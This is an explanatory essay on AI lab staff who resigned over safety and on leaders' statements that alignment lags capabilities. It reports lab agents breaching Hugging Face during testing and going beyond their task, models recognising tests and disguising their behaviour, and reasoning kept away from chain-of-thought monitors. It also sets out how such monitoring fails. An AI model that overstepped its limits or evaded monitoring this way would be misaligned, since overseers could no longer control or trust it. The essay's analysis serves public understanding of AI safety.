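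Adler said, "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today." He knew OpenAI's work from the inside, but he could judge Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's mostly from what they published and what people told him. The claim is still easy to accept, because OpenAI had conceded the most important part of it when it announced the superalignment team. He also predicted that the faster the labs race, the less likely anyone is to find a solution in time. That is plausible, though not certain. Alignment researchers would have fewer years to work, but they would also have better AI models to help them, which the superalignment plan had relied on.

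Most of the thread was about the race. Adler wrote that "we're stuck in a really bad equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Even if one lab wants to develop AGI responsibly, its rivals can cut corners to catch up. The careful lab must then hurry too or lose its lead, and eventually every lab hurries. Leike had treated OpenAI as free to change course, but on Adler's account, changing one company's culture wouldn't do much. He hoped instead that the labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop the race.

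On the day Adler posted, investors were selling technology shares because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to have matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. His public statement that a rival's product had changed his launch dates is better evidence for the race claim than anything in Adler's thread. It doesn't show that OpenAI shortened any safety tests, since the company could have already finished testing those releases.

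Adler offered no evidence from inside OpenAI. He said that the pace of AI development left him "pretty terrified" and that he wondered whether humanity would survive long enough for him to retire, but also that he would miss many parts of the job. He did not accuse any manager of overruling him, although he had worked on the safety of product launches and would have been in a position to know. He made few claims about OpenAI that the company could have denied, and Nolan reports no reply from it.

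### David Robinson

Robinson published his essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, which made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) says he had led transparency work on the safety team. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026) adds that he led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

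The framework Robinson drafted is presumably the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas of capability that could bring new risks of severe harm. According to the summary of his views in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the culture and thinks neither regulations nor new laws will be enough to fix it. His authorship matters because he was saying that good rules don't make a company careful after writing the company's rules himself.

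He thinks AI companies in general aren't being "nearly careful enough". In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, he describes his former OpenAI colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and falls short of the care he believes it needs. This claim about OpenAI's priorities is more direct than those Brundage, Campbell or Adler had made.

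Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems, and improves the guardrails in response. He calls this trial and error, and wrote that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". A company that relies on failures to find out where its guardrails are weak will keep having failures, and they will do more damage as systems become more capable. He then quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier, on the real risk that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If Christiano is right, Robinson argues, trial and error has to end, because companies may not get another attempt after such a failure and would need to get things nearly right the first time.

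OpenAI had already published a defence of its method, which thezvi quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company used to imagine AGI as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. In that case, people could only practise for the jump, and it would make sense to treat fairly weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks that studying each one in use is how to make the next one safe.

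Robinson could be right even if progress is gradual. Small steps make it more likely that lessons from one model will apply to the next, but they don't limit how much harm a failure does once models are very powerful. Total harm could still fall if guardrails improve quickly enough to make failures rarer faster than they become worse. But that reply only works for damage people can recover from, so the disagreement depends on how close an unrecoverable catastrophe is. Robinson relies on Christiano's judgement about that.

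His main example was that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing that summer. He also cited a later case in which a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not automatically stop a training run. He asked readers to picture autonomous agents behaving like ransomware gangs that never sleep and lock up hospitals. The real incidents support his view that the failures are getting bigger. They support his complaint about sprinting between launches less strongly, because both happened before release, during testing and training. An agent could still have escaped from a test if OpenAI had launched models less often.

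Robinson proposed that AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, which use several layers of protection and slow, careful planning to keep inevitable human mistakes from ending in disaster. For example, if three safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million.

The hard part is making the safeguards independent. Unlike a reactor, which doesn't try to get around its own cooling system, a capable AI agent trying to get past one safeguard may well find a way past the others too. The third layer then adds much less protection than calculated. Airlines and nuclear operators also learned much of what they know from accidents, so following their example wouldn't eliminate trial and error, only improve the chance of surviving the errors.

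Robinson seems to have seen part of this problem, because he also called for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models. According to ifanr, he pointed out that the field lacks even a complete definition of alignment and that models may be able to recognise a test and disguise their behaviour. These technical claims are a little hard to reconcile with his line that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." That is true of running an airport, but nobody yet knows how to do the science he asks for.

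The easiest claim to check in Robinson's essay is about staffing, because OpenAI could refute it by naming people. He wrote that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. He might have missed a few, since OpenAI had about 1,700 employees by late 2024, but a safety team that borrowed seriously from those industries would surely have introduced its framework's lead author to one of them. In the accounts of his essay, he does not say that any of the 12 safety reports was false, that a launch broke the framework, or that a particular manager overruled a particular warning, any of which would have required him to explain his own part in it.

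In a response that Constantin takes from Bloomberg, OpenAI said it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it is making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The first three measures are sensible, but they look a lot like the method Robinson described, in which the company finds a problem and then strengthens the guardrail. The last does answer him, but nobody can hold OpenAI to it until the company says how it measures what it can safely manage.

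The company's actions that week were a better reply than its statement. Constantin reports that it had just shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed the company's safety tests, and it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A company that cared only about the next launch would not have done either. Robinson could answer that the company found the problems late, after years of working in a way that made them likely.

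ifanr found that most commenters on the forum Hacker News doubted Robinson's motives, joking that people discover their consciences once their share options have vested, and that some suspected a publicity stunt for OpenAI's stock market listing. One defender replied that having enough money to speak freely doesn't make what a person says false. After Ezra Klein interviewed Robinson, Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* asked in its headline whether he was a reliable narrator. His reliability matters for claims readers have to take on trust, such as what his colleagues had or hadn't done before they joined, but the argument about trial and error doesn't depend on it. One reader on X praised the essay for treating safety as a practical subject with its own literature and established good practice.

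### Departures about something else

Journalists often group these four with people who left OpenAI for other reasons. Suchir Balaji, an AI researcher, left in August 2024 after nearly four years because he had concluded that OpenAI broke copyright law by training its models on material from the web. He also thought chatbots did society more harm than good, largely by ruining the businesses whose work they were trained on. OpenAI replied that it trains on publicly available data and that fair use protects the practice. Balaji could be right about copyright even if OpenAI's safety work were excellent. Meyer nevertheless covered him and Brundage in one article, writing that both cases raised serious questions about the company's methods, culture and direction.

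Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics teams since November 2024, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the US Department of Defense. Her concerns were surveillance and autonomous weapons (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons*). Kalinowski said she was leaving on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), which also reports that she objected to how the company had gone about the deal. This objection partly resembles Robinson's complaint about haste. But she worried about what a customer might do with AI that works as intended, and better alignment might make a weapon more useful to the army that owns it.

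Zoë Hitzig's case is more borderline. She resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in February 2026 with an essay in *The New York Times* that expressed "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate its users. Manipulation counts as a safety problem on a broad definition, and advertising gives a company a commercial reason to permit it. But Hitzig was objecting to a business model, which a company could adopt or drop without changing how well anyone can control its next system. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* introduced her resignation with a line about researchers who build safety guardrails walking away. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) included her under a headline warning that "the world is in peril", a phrase from the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who worked at Anthropic.

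Balaji, Kalinowski and Hitzig quit OpenAI in protest, but none of them said that safety work lags capabilities. Counting them as witnesses to that claim would raise the total from four to seven without adding any evidence for it. Lists of departures are even weaker evidence. Gizmodo's timeline includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, and Johannes Heidecke, who ran the company's safety teams, but it gives no reason why either of them left. A company with well over a thousand employees loses some senior people every year, whatever its safety record.

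The three cases are slightly relevant to the wider question of whether OpenAI lets commercial aims override its staff's other objections. Someone convinced by Balaji or Hitzig could reasonably become slightly more suspicious of the company's safety decisions too. But they would be judging the company's character by its conduct in another area, which is much weaker evidence than a statement from someone who worked on those decisions.

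## Is the complaint confined to OpenAI?

The complaint isn't confined to OpenAI, but it differs by company. People have also left Google, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with warnings. Former xAI employees describe something close to neglect of safety. The most widely read resignation from Anthropic came from a researcher who thought its safety work was sincere but that the company was still endangering everyone.

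### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 after a decade with the company. His research on neural networks, which underlie all of today's leading AI models, later won him a share of the Nobel Prize in physics. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He thought companies shouldn't scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them.

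In Hinton's view, Google had also been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, holding back systems that might do harm. Then Microsoft threatened Google's main business by adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google hurried to release the same kind of product. He feared that nobody could stop the competition between the two companies.

Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company, and that Google "has acted very responsibly". He posted this to correct some readers who had concluded, earlier the same day, that he quit to criticise Google.

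In an April 2025 interview with CBS News, Hinton said AI companies should devote far more of their computing power to safety research, suggesting "like a third". That goes well beyond OpenAI's 20% pledge, because the amount would grow with every new data centre. The figure is a rough judgement of how much the problem warrants. Hinton had left Google two years earlier, so he couldn't say from experience how much the labs were using for safety. CBS News asked the labs what share of their computing power went to safety research, and none gave a number.

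### Mrinank Sharma's letter

For years Anthropic mostly escaped this kind of criticism. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman recall in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that its founders were OpenAI employees who had left because of worries about safety. Some of OpenAI's later critics, including Leike, went to work at Anthropic.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted a resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026 in which he wrote that "the world is in peril". According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'*, many AI researchers and commentators suspected that compromises on safety had led him to resign.

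Sharma's letter offers very little evidence that the complaint extends to Anthropic. He said the peril came from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, so his most quoted line isn't about Anthropic and is only partly about AI. Global News reported that he was proud of his work, felt he had achieved what he hoped to, and wanted to take a degree in poetry and devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech". The achievements he listed included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that had been put into use. He probably would not have written that if Anthropic had ignored his team.

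One passage in Sharma's letter does concern the company. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and on employees who "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He named no decision, manager or model, and wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large. So although the passage sounds like a claim about the company's priorities, it could describe staff who nearly always resisted the pressure as well as staff who nearly always gave in. His talk of courageous speech might make a reader suspect that he was holding something back, but readers can't assess what he hasn't said.

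### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was far more direct. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why that evening in a thread on X, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces. He had spent three years doing pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and research on it makes models more capable. Unlike Leike or Sharma, Coxon had no safety team whose budget he might want to defend, but he also had no special knowledge of how managers treated such teams.

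"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He used "self-improving" to mean recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He expected AI systems to become superhuman soon, able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

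Coxon added that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that they aren't saying so as a marketing stunt. By his account, many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but admit in private that they are afraid. His colleagues can confirm or deny this, and two of them, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) relays a New York Times report on an internal Anthropic chat, in which one employee said Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. He seems to have described his colleagues' fears accurately, though those fears could still be mistaken.

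He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must do it themselves.

Coxon accuses OpenAI of complacency. His charge resembles what Leike and Robinson said about the company's culture, but it is vaguer than either of theirs. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so most of his three years must have been at OpenAI, yet he gave OpenAI only one sentence of its own and said much more about Anthropic's reasoning.

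Coxon called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (its workplace chat). He argued that a company should need extraordinary confidence that no better course was available before trying to "speedrun alignment", or solve it as fast as possible. He thought better courses might well be available, and believed that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a slower pace. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

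Coxon finished by asking researchers at the labs whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He wrote that they could keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions. He was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

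### What Coxon had seen at Anthropic

Coxon narrowed his accusation considerably in an interview with Axios the day after his thread. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process".

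Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he told The Wall Street Journal that its safety work was sincere but that competition made trade-offs hard to avoid, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026). He made a claim about the AI race and a forecast, but his evidence favours Anthropic on whether it had already let competition override safety, so anyone who cites him as a witness to corner-cutting there has misread him. That evidence isn't strong, because a pretraining researcher could easily spend four months at a company without hearing about a shortened test.

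Some coverage made this less clear. The headline on Mills's own article called Coxon a whistleblower, although he had disclosed no misconduct. When Fortune republished the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the headline said Coxon had quit in alarm at what he saw in three years "working at the lab", but he had spent four months at Anthropic.

Coxon told Mills that, in his own work, models recognising when someone is testing them had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outsiders don't have to take his word for this, since Bengio and colleagues had found the same trend in published research. Coxon said the growing difficulty of monitoring models, combined with the pressure to win, had been his breaking point. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds shares in OpenAI.

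### Could Anthropic have stayed out of the race?

A week after resigning, Coxon went further in answers to questions on X, according to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. He said Anthropic's leaders justify working at the frontier by its expected results, and that they are wrong to do so. He argued that even if the race is inevitable, a company should not take part in it.

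The reasoning he was attacking is roughly that somebody will build superintelligence soon whatever Anthropic does, and that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead. On this view, the world is safer if Anthropic stays in front, even though what it is building might kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended this view. He recently told CNN that if the company moved too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology, which would also make things much more likely to go wrong.

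Coxon had two answers to this. The moral one, that a company shouldn't join even an unavoidable race, is hard to accept on its own. If a careful competitor would lower the risk of extinction by joining, then staying out spares it from complicity but leaves everyone else in more danger.

Coxon's factual answer is better. He said Anthropic's leaders had largely started the latest race, the one towards recursive self-improvement, because they thought it was inevitable. He also said Anthropic was pushing so hard that OpenAI had to drop Sora, its video generator, along with other side projects. If he is right, Anthropic's participation makes its competitors move faster as well as affecting who leads, and Amodei's argument has to account for that harm. Coxon moved between the companies in about May 2026, so he knew both while this competition was intensifying. Still, a pretraining researcher might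 not know why OpenAI's executives cancelled a product, and they could have had several reasons.

He also thought Anthropic's leaders distrusted the Chinese and American governments too much and didn't believe negotiations could succeed. In the Axios interview he had spoken of "excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. A belief that rivals will never cooperate is hard to test, because a company that holds it probably won't make a serious offer, so nobody finds out whether the rivals would have accepted.

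People more senior than Coxon had made versions of this argument at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), which thought the difference this time was that the post drew more than 100 million views and the public was readier to listen. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, adds that most earlier criticism of this kind was aimed at OpenAI, whereas Coxon was criticising Anthropic, which had presented itself as the alternative.

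### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic took a few days to answer Coxon properly. Neither it nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press. Gold and colleagues report that when CNN asked for comment, Anthropic directed reporters to a follow-up post by Hubinger, who had written that the company acknowledges the concern in its risk report but finds little chance of present systems gaining that kind of power. This didn't address Coxon's fear, which was about systems the labs had yet to build.

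An Anthropic spokesperson then gave a fuller reply, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about both AI's benefits and its "unprecedented risks". It pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy and its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models".

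Coxon could accept nearly all of this, because he hadn't said that Anthropic's safeguards were weaker than its rivals'. He had more or less accused it of being the most careful company in a reckless race. The policy is also a weaker defence since Anthropic abandoned one of its unilateral commitments in February, as The Next Web notes.

The last part of the reply comes close to agreeing with Coxon, since Anthropic also wants the labs to coordinate. The word "lawful" is probably there because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, a real obstacle that a single company can't remove. But the spokesperson spoke of pacing releases, while Coxon was worried about what happens before release. Under an agreement that covered only launches, a lab could still spend a year using its models to build better ones without releasing anything.

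### Departures from Google DeepMind

Within a week of Coxon's thread, two former safety researchers at Google DeepMind had also issued warnings. Bilal Chughtai's came closest to the complaint that safety lags capabilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, reports his warning that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, which applies to Google's competitors as much as to Google.

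Chughtai left in July but didn't speak publicly about his fears until September, according to *Эксперт по безопасности ИИ ушёл из Google DeepMind из-за страха за человечество* (2026), an article on the Russian tabloid site Life.ru. If the July date is right, Coxon can't have inspired him to leave, though Coxon's enormous audience may well have encouraged him to talk. Some of the cluster of warnings that week probably came from people with old worries who noticed that the public had begun to listen, rather than from a sudden discovery inside the labs.

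Josh Engels, who had recently left DeepMind's AGI safety team, warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within the next five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). The forecast is broad, since "immense harm" could mean extinction or a series of very destructive cyberattacks, which would not require superintelligence.

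Both men worked on safety at a company that Hinton had made a point of calling responsible three years earlier. Their warnings don't contradict him. A lab can behave responsibly by industry standards while its researchers still lack a method for controlling future systems, which was roughly Hinton's own position when he left.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in July 2026 after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance by AI. His objection, like Kalinowski's at OpenAI, was to how a customer might use the technology, not to the state of safety work. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Turner spent months urging stronger restrictions and that around 600 Google employees had opposed the agreement, which involves classified work. His case is some evidence of how Google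 handles dissent, since months of arguing from inside didn't get him the terms he wanted.

The unease appears to extend to people who haven't resigned. Egypt Independent reports that about a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described colleagues organising through encrypted chats and private dinners to raise awareness of the risks, and that some had pressed senior executives to pause development. A dozen is a tiny fraction of those companies' staff, but the report adds Meta to the companies where insiders have this worry.

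### xAI

The accusations against xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, are blunter, but the accusers' reliability is harder to judge. The first prominent accusers were employees of rival labs, who spoke under their own names. In July 2025, just after an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests. Leading labs usually publish such a report, commonly called a system card or model card, for a new model.

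Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who later sided with Coxon, called launching Grok 4 without documentation of its safety testing "reckless". Both worked for xAI's competitors, as Barak acknowledged in his post, but anyone could check their central point, that xAI had not published a report on that testing.

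Barak and Marks's complaint about xAI's documentation of Grok 4 was right when they made it, but the suggestion that xAI had done nothing to assess the model was probably too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card in August. Marks conceded that OpenAI, Google and his own company had problems with their release practices. Google, for instance, had taken weeks to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring.

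In February 2026 The Verge quoted anonymous former xAI employees. One said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another said that Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he associated safety with censorship. The second account goes well beyond Leike's remark about shiny products, because it describes an owner who thought at least some safety work made the product worse.

Musk replied to such criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job at xAI and that a separate department would be for show. OpenAI's defenders had made a milder version of this argument when the company broke up its superalignment team. The argument has some merit, but it works only if someone can point to the safety work that everyone is doing, and xAI had been slow to publish its own.

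Readers can't tell whether The Verge's sources worked on safety or how much they saw. It's also unclear how far their concerns matched those of Coxon or Chughtai. A company could have permissive content rules, letting its chatbot be rude, sexual or offensive, while working hard to keep advanced systems under control. But a lab that has trouble keeping its chatbot from praising Hitler has given people a reason to doubt that it can handle harder problems.

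### Neglect and racing

Ranking the labs by their number of complaints would be misleading, though OpenAI would come out worst by a wide margin. A company that employs few safety researchers will have few who resign in protest, so xAI could rank better than OpenAI because it gave safety less attention. Anthropic took in people who had already left OpenAI unhappy and who might be slow to criticise the place they had chosen instead.

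The kinds of claim made about each company are more informative. OpenAI is the only company where former insiders have said in any detail that a safety team was short of computing power. Sharma and Coxon made no such claim about Anthropic, and Hinton addressed his demand for a third of computing power to the whole industry. Claims about priorities are strongest at xAI, if the anonymous accounts are right, and next strongest at OpenAI, where Leike and Robinson made them under their own names. The closest to such a claim at Anthropic is Sharma's sentence about pressure, and Coxon's testimony mildly suggests the opposite. Technical claims come from everywhere, as one would expect if the gap is in the science.

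Competition is a poor excuse for xAI's failure to publish a safety report on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI faced the same competition in the summer of 2025 and usually published theirs, though sometimes late. xAI could fix the problem on its own, and partly did so within weeks. More generally, leaders accused of neglecting safety can respond by spending more on it, testing longer or publishing what they find. A researcher who can't persuade them can look for a better employer.

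Coxon's charge against Anthropic has no such remedy. More safety staff wouldn't answer it, because he already thought the staff were sincere, and longer testing might only let a rival get ahead. Anthropic could slow down alone, but its leaders think that would make things worse. If they're right about their rivals, careful people inside the company can do little, though they can do more than they believe if Coxon is right that Anthropic's own speed helped set the pace. Leike had responded to neglect at OpenAI by moving to Anthropic. Coxon made the same move two years later, drawn by the same reputation, and after four months decided there was no lab left to move to.

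## What have researchers and leaders said while still in their jobs?

Coxon resigned, but much more senior people at the same companies have published many of the same worries and stayed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in April 2025, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, two days before Coxon left. Both had also signed a joint statement in July 2026 with more than a thousand other employees of AI companies. Serving leaders mostly make technical claims and claims about the AI race. They seldom say that their own company gives its safety teams too few chips or puts launches first, since they would be criticizing themselves.

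### Amodei on understanding the models

Interpretability is research into what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that this research has to mature before models become overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that AI as a whole was "further ahead than our efforts at interpretability" and advancing very quickly.

Amodei conceded that developers couldn't say precisely why a model chose one word over another, and said people outside the field were right to find this alarming. Programmers can explain why ordinary software does something because a person wrote the instructions, but nobody writes the instructions inside a model.

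Amodei blamed the stalemate over misaligned AI partly on developers' inability to see why models act as they do. Without that knowledge, they can't rule out that a model will deceive people or seek power, and they can't catch it "red-handed" planning to. In 2025 the fear therefore still rested largely on theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. Amodei sympathised with both groups. Questioning a model doesn't help much, because a deceptive one would lie. He compared it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

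Amodei thought the research was finally making progress. By his account, Anthropic first found that most of a language model's neurons responded to many unrelated concepts, because the model stored more concepts than it had neurons. Researchers then used a technique from signal processing to find combinations of neurons that each matched a single concept. Anthropic found over 30 million of these combinations in one mid-sized commercial model. Amodei guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found 3% or less of the total.

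Researchers had also begun tracing how the concepts connect. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" concept triggers "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Researchers had found only a few such chains, by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions. In a more practical test, one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

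Amodei wanted something like a brain scan for leading models, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of faults, including any tendency to lie. He would "bet strongly" on having it within 5–10 years, which means by some point between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan could come three to nine years too late. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

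Anthropic's official goal, for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, was more ambitious than its chief executive's bet. Perhaps detecting "most problems" is easier than the full scan, or perhaps the company only hoped to meet its target. Either way, Amodei gave outsiders a claim with a date, which insiders rarely do.

He asked more of other companies and governments than of Anthropic. He urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability, and said Anthropic was "doubling down" without saying how many people or chips that meant. He asked governments for light rules on disclosing safety practices and tighter controls on selling chips to China. He reasoned that if those controls gave democracies a lead of a year or two, they could use part of it to understand their models before going further. He expected that without a lead, rivalry with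 China would make any slowdown practically impossible.

Export controls would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei may still be right, but his argument would be more convincing if he had said what Anthropic would do in 2027 if genius-level AI arrived before the tools to scan it. In later writing quoted by Transformer, he expected trouble to be especially likely when AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they would then have many more ways to hide what they were doing.

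### Pachocki on what no lab has solved

Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's main tool for checking its models was becoming less reliable. This was worse news than Amodei's, who was waiting for a tool that didn't exist yet.

Pachocki strongly expected, based on internal results, that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he was concerned that nobody was prepared for what would follow. He described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. He also wrote that current training methods tend to improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Good values are surely among the hardest things to measure, so this alone gives some reason to expect alignment to lag.

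Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment is whether an AI system tries to do what someone asked, which includes working out what the person meant. Value alignment is whether it holds to broad principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when it meets a situation nobody planned for. Suppose a user tells an agent to finish a report by morning, and the agent finds it can only do so by using a colleague's password. A system with goal alignment alone might well use it. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run.

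The basic difficulty with value alignment is generalisation, meaning whether what a model learned in training carries over to new situations. Smarter models work on more abstract problems in less familiar settings, increasingly alongside other AI systems. Pachocki wants them to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is watching.

Developers mainly use two approaches, and he finds a weakness in each. One is to reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning. Other AI systems usually grade the model by comparing its actions with a written description of how it should behave. This works very well in the average case, but the model may not apply the lesson to situations that didn't come up in training. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they respected a rule against manipulating people into giving them access. But they had apparently learned the rule without the reason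 for it, since they still took other actions well outside their task and contrary to the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere.

The other approach relies on the large body of human writing that a model learns from in pretraining. Developers can add texts that encourage good values, or steer the model towards the better characters it has read about. Pachocki objects that later training can undo this. If developers train a model with good values hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its reasoning to permit whatever achieves the goal, as people do in motivated reasoning. He thought this had probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

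Pachocki, who is in charge of OpenAI's research, wrote that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to benefit from some advances OpenAI had been working on for a long time, and that it was "significantly better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. But he added that progress in alignment that generalises "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence", which is the complaint that safety lags capabilities. On his account, it isn't enough for each model to be better aligned than the last, because each can also do more damage.

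He gave no figure for Astra's improvement. The improvement could be that the model misbehaved less often in tests, or that its values would hold up better in new situations. Only the second would be progress on the problem he considers most important.

### Why reading a model's reasoning is getting less reliable

OpenAI needs a good way to check which kind of improvement it has. Pachocki wrote that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, or is likely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. So he considers the ability to test alignment arguably even more important, for now, than the methods for producing it.

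OpenAI's main bet has been on monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. If developers reward only the result during training and never the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. A person or another AI system can then read the reasoning and see what the model is planning. If developers also punished suspicious thoughts, the model might only learn to stop writing them down.

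OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the company did this mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

According to OpenAI's own evaluations, this kind of monitoring is becoming steadily less dependable. Pachocki gives several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate from what it supervises. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning, so they can do more of their thinking where nobody can read it.

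He thinks the decline may not be permanent. He hopes researchers can learn which kinds of training damage the chain of thought and build monitors that also look directly at a model's internal workings. Such monitors would need some of the progress Amodei was hoping for. Still, he expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can advance.

Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring remains critical for studying models of Astra's class, but that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. This makes it harder to assess the claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The claim may be true, but OpenAI will have weaker grounds for saying the same about each new model unless its researchers find a better way to check.

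### Pachocki's case for continuing

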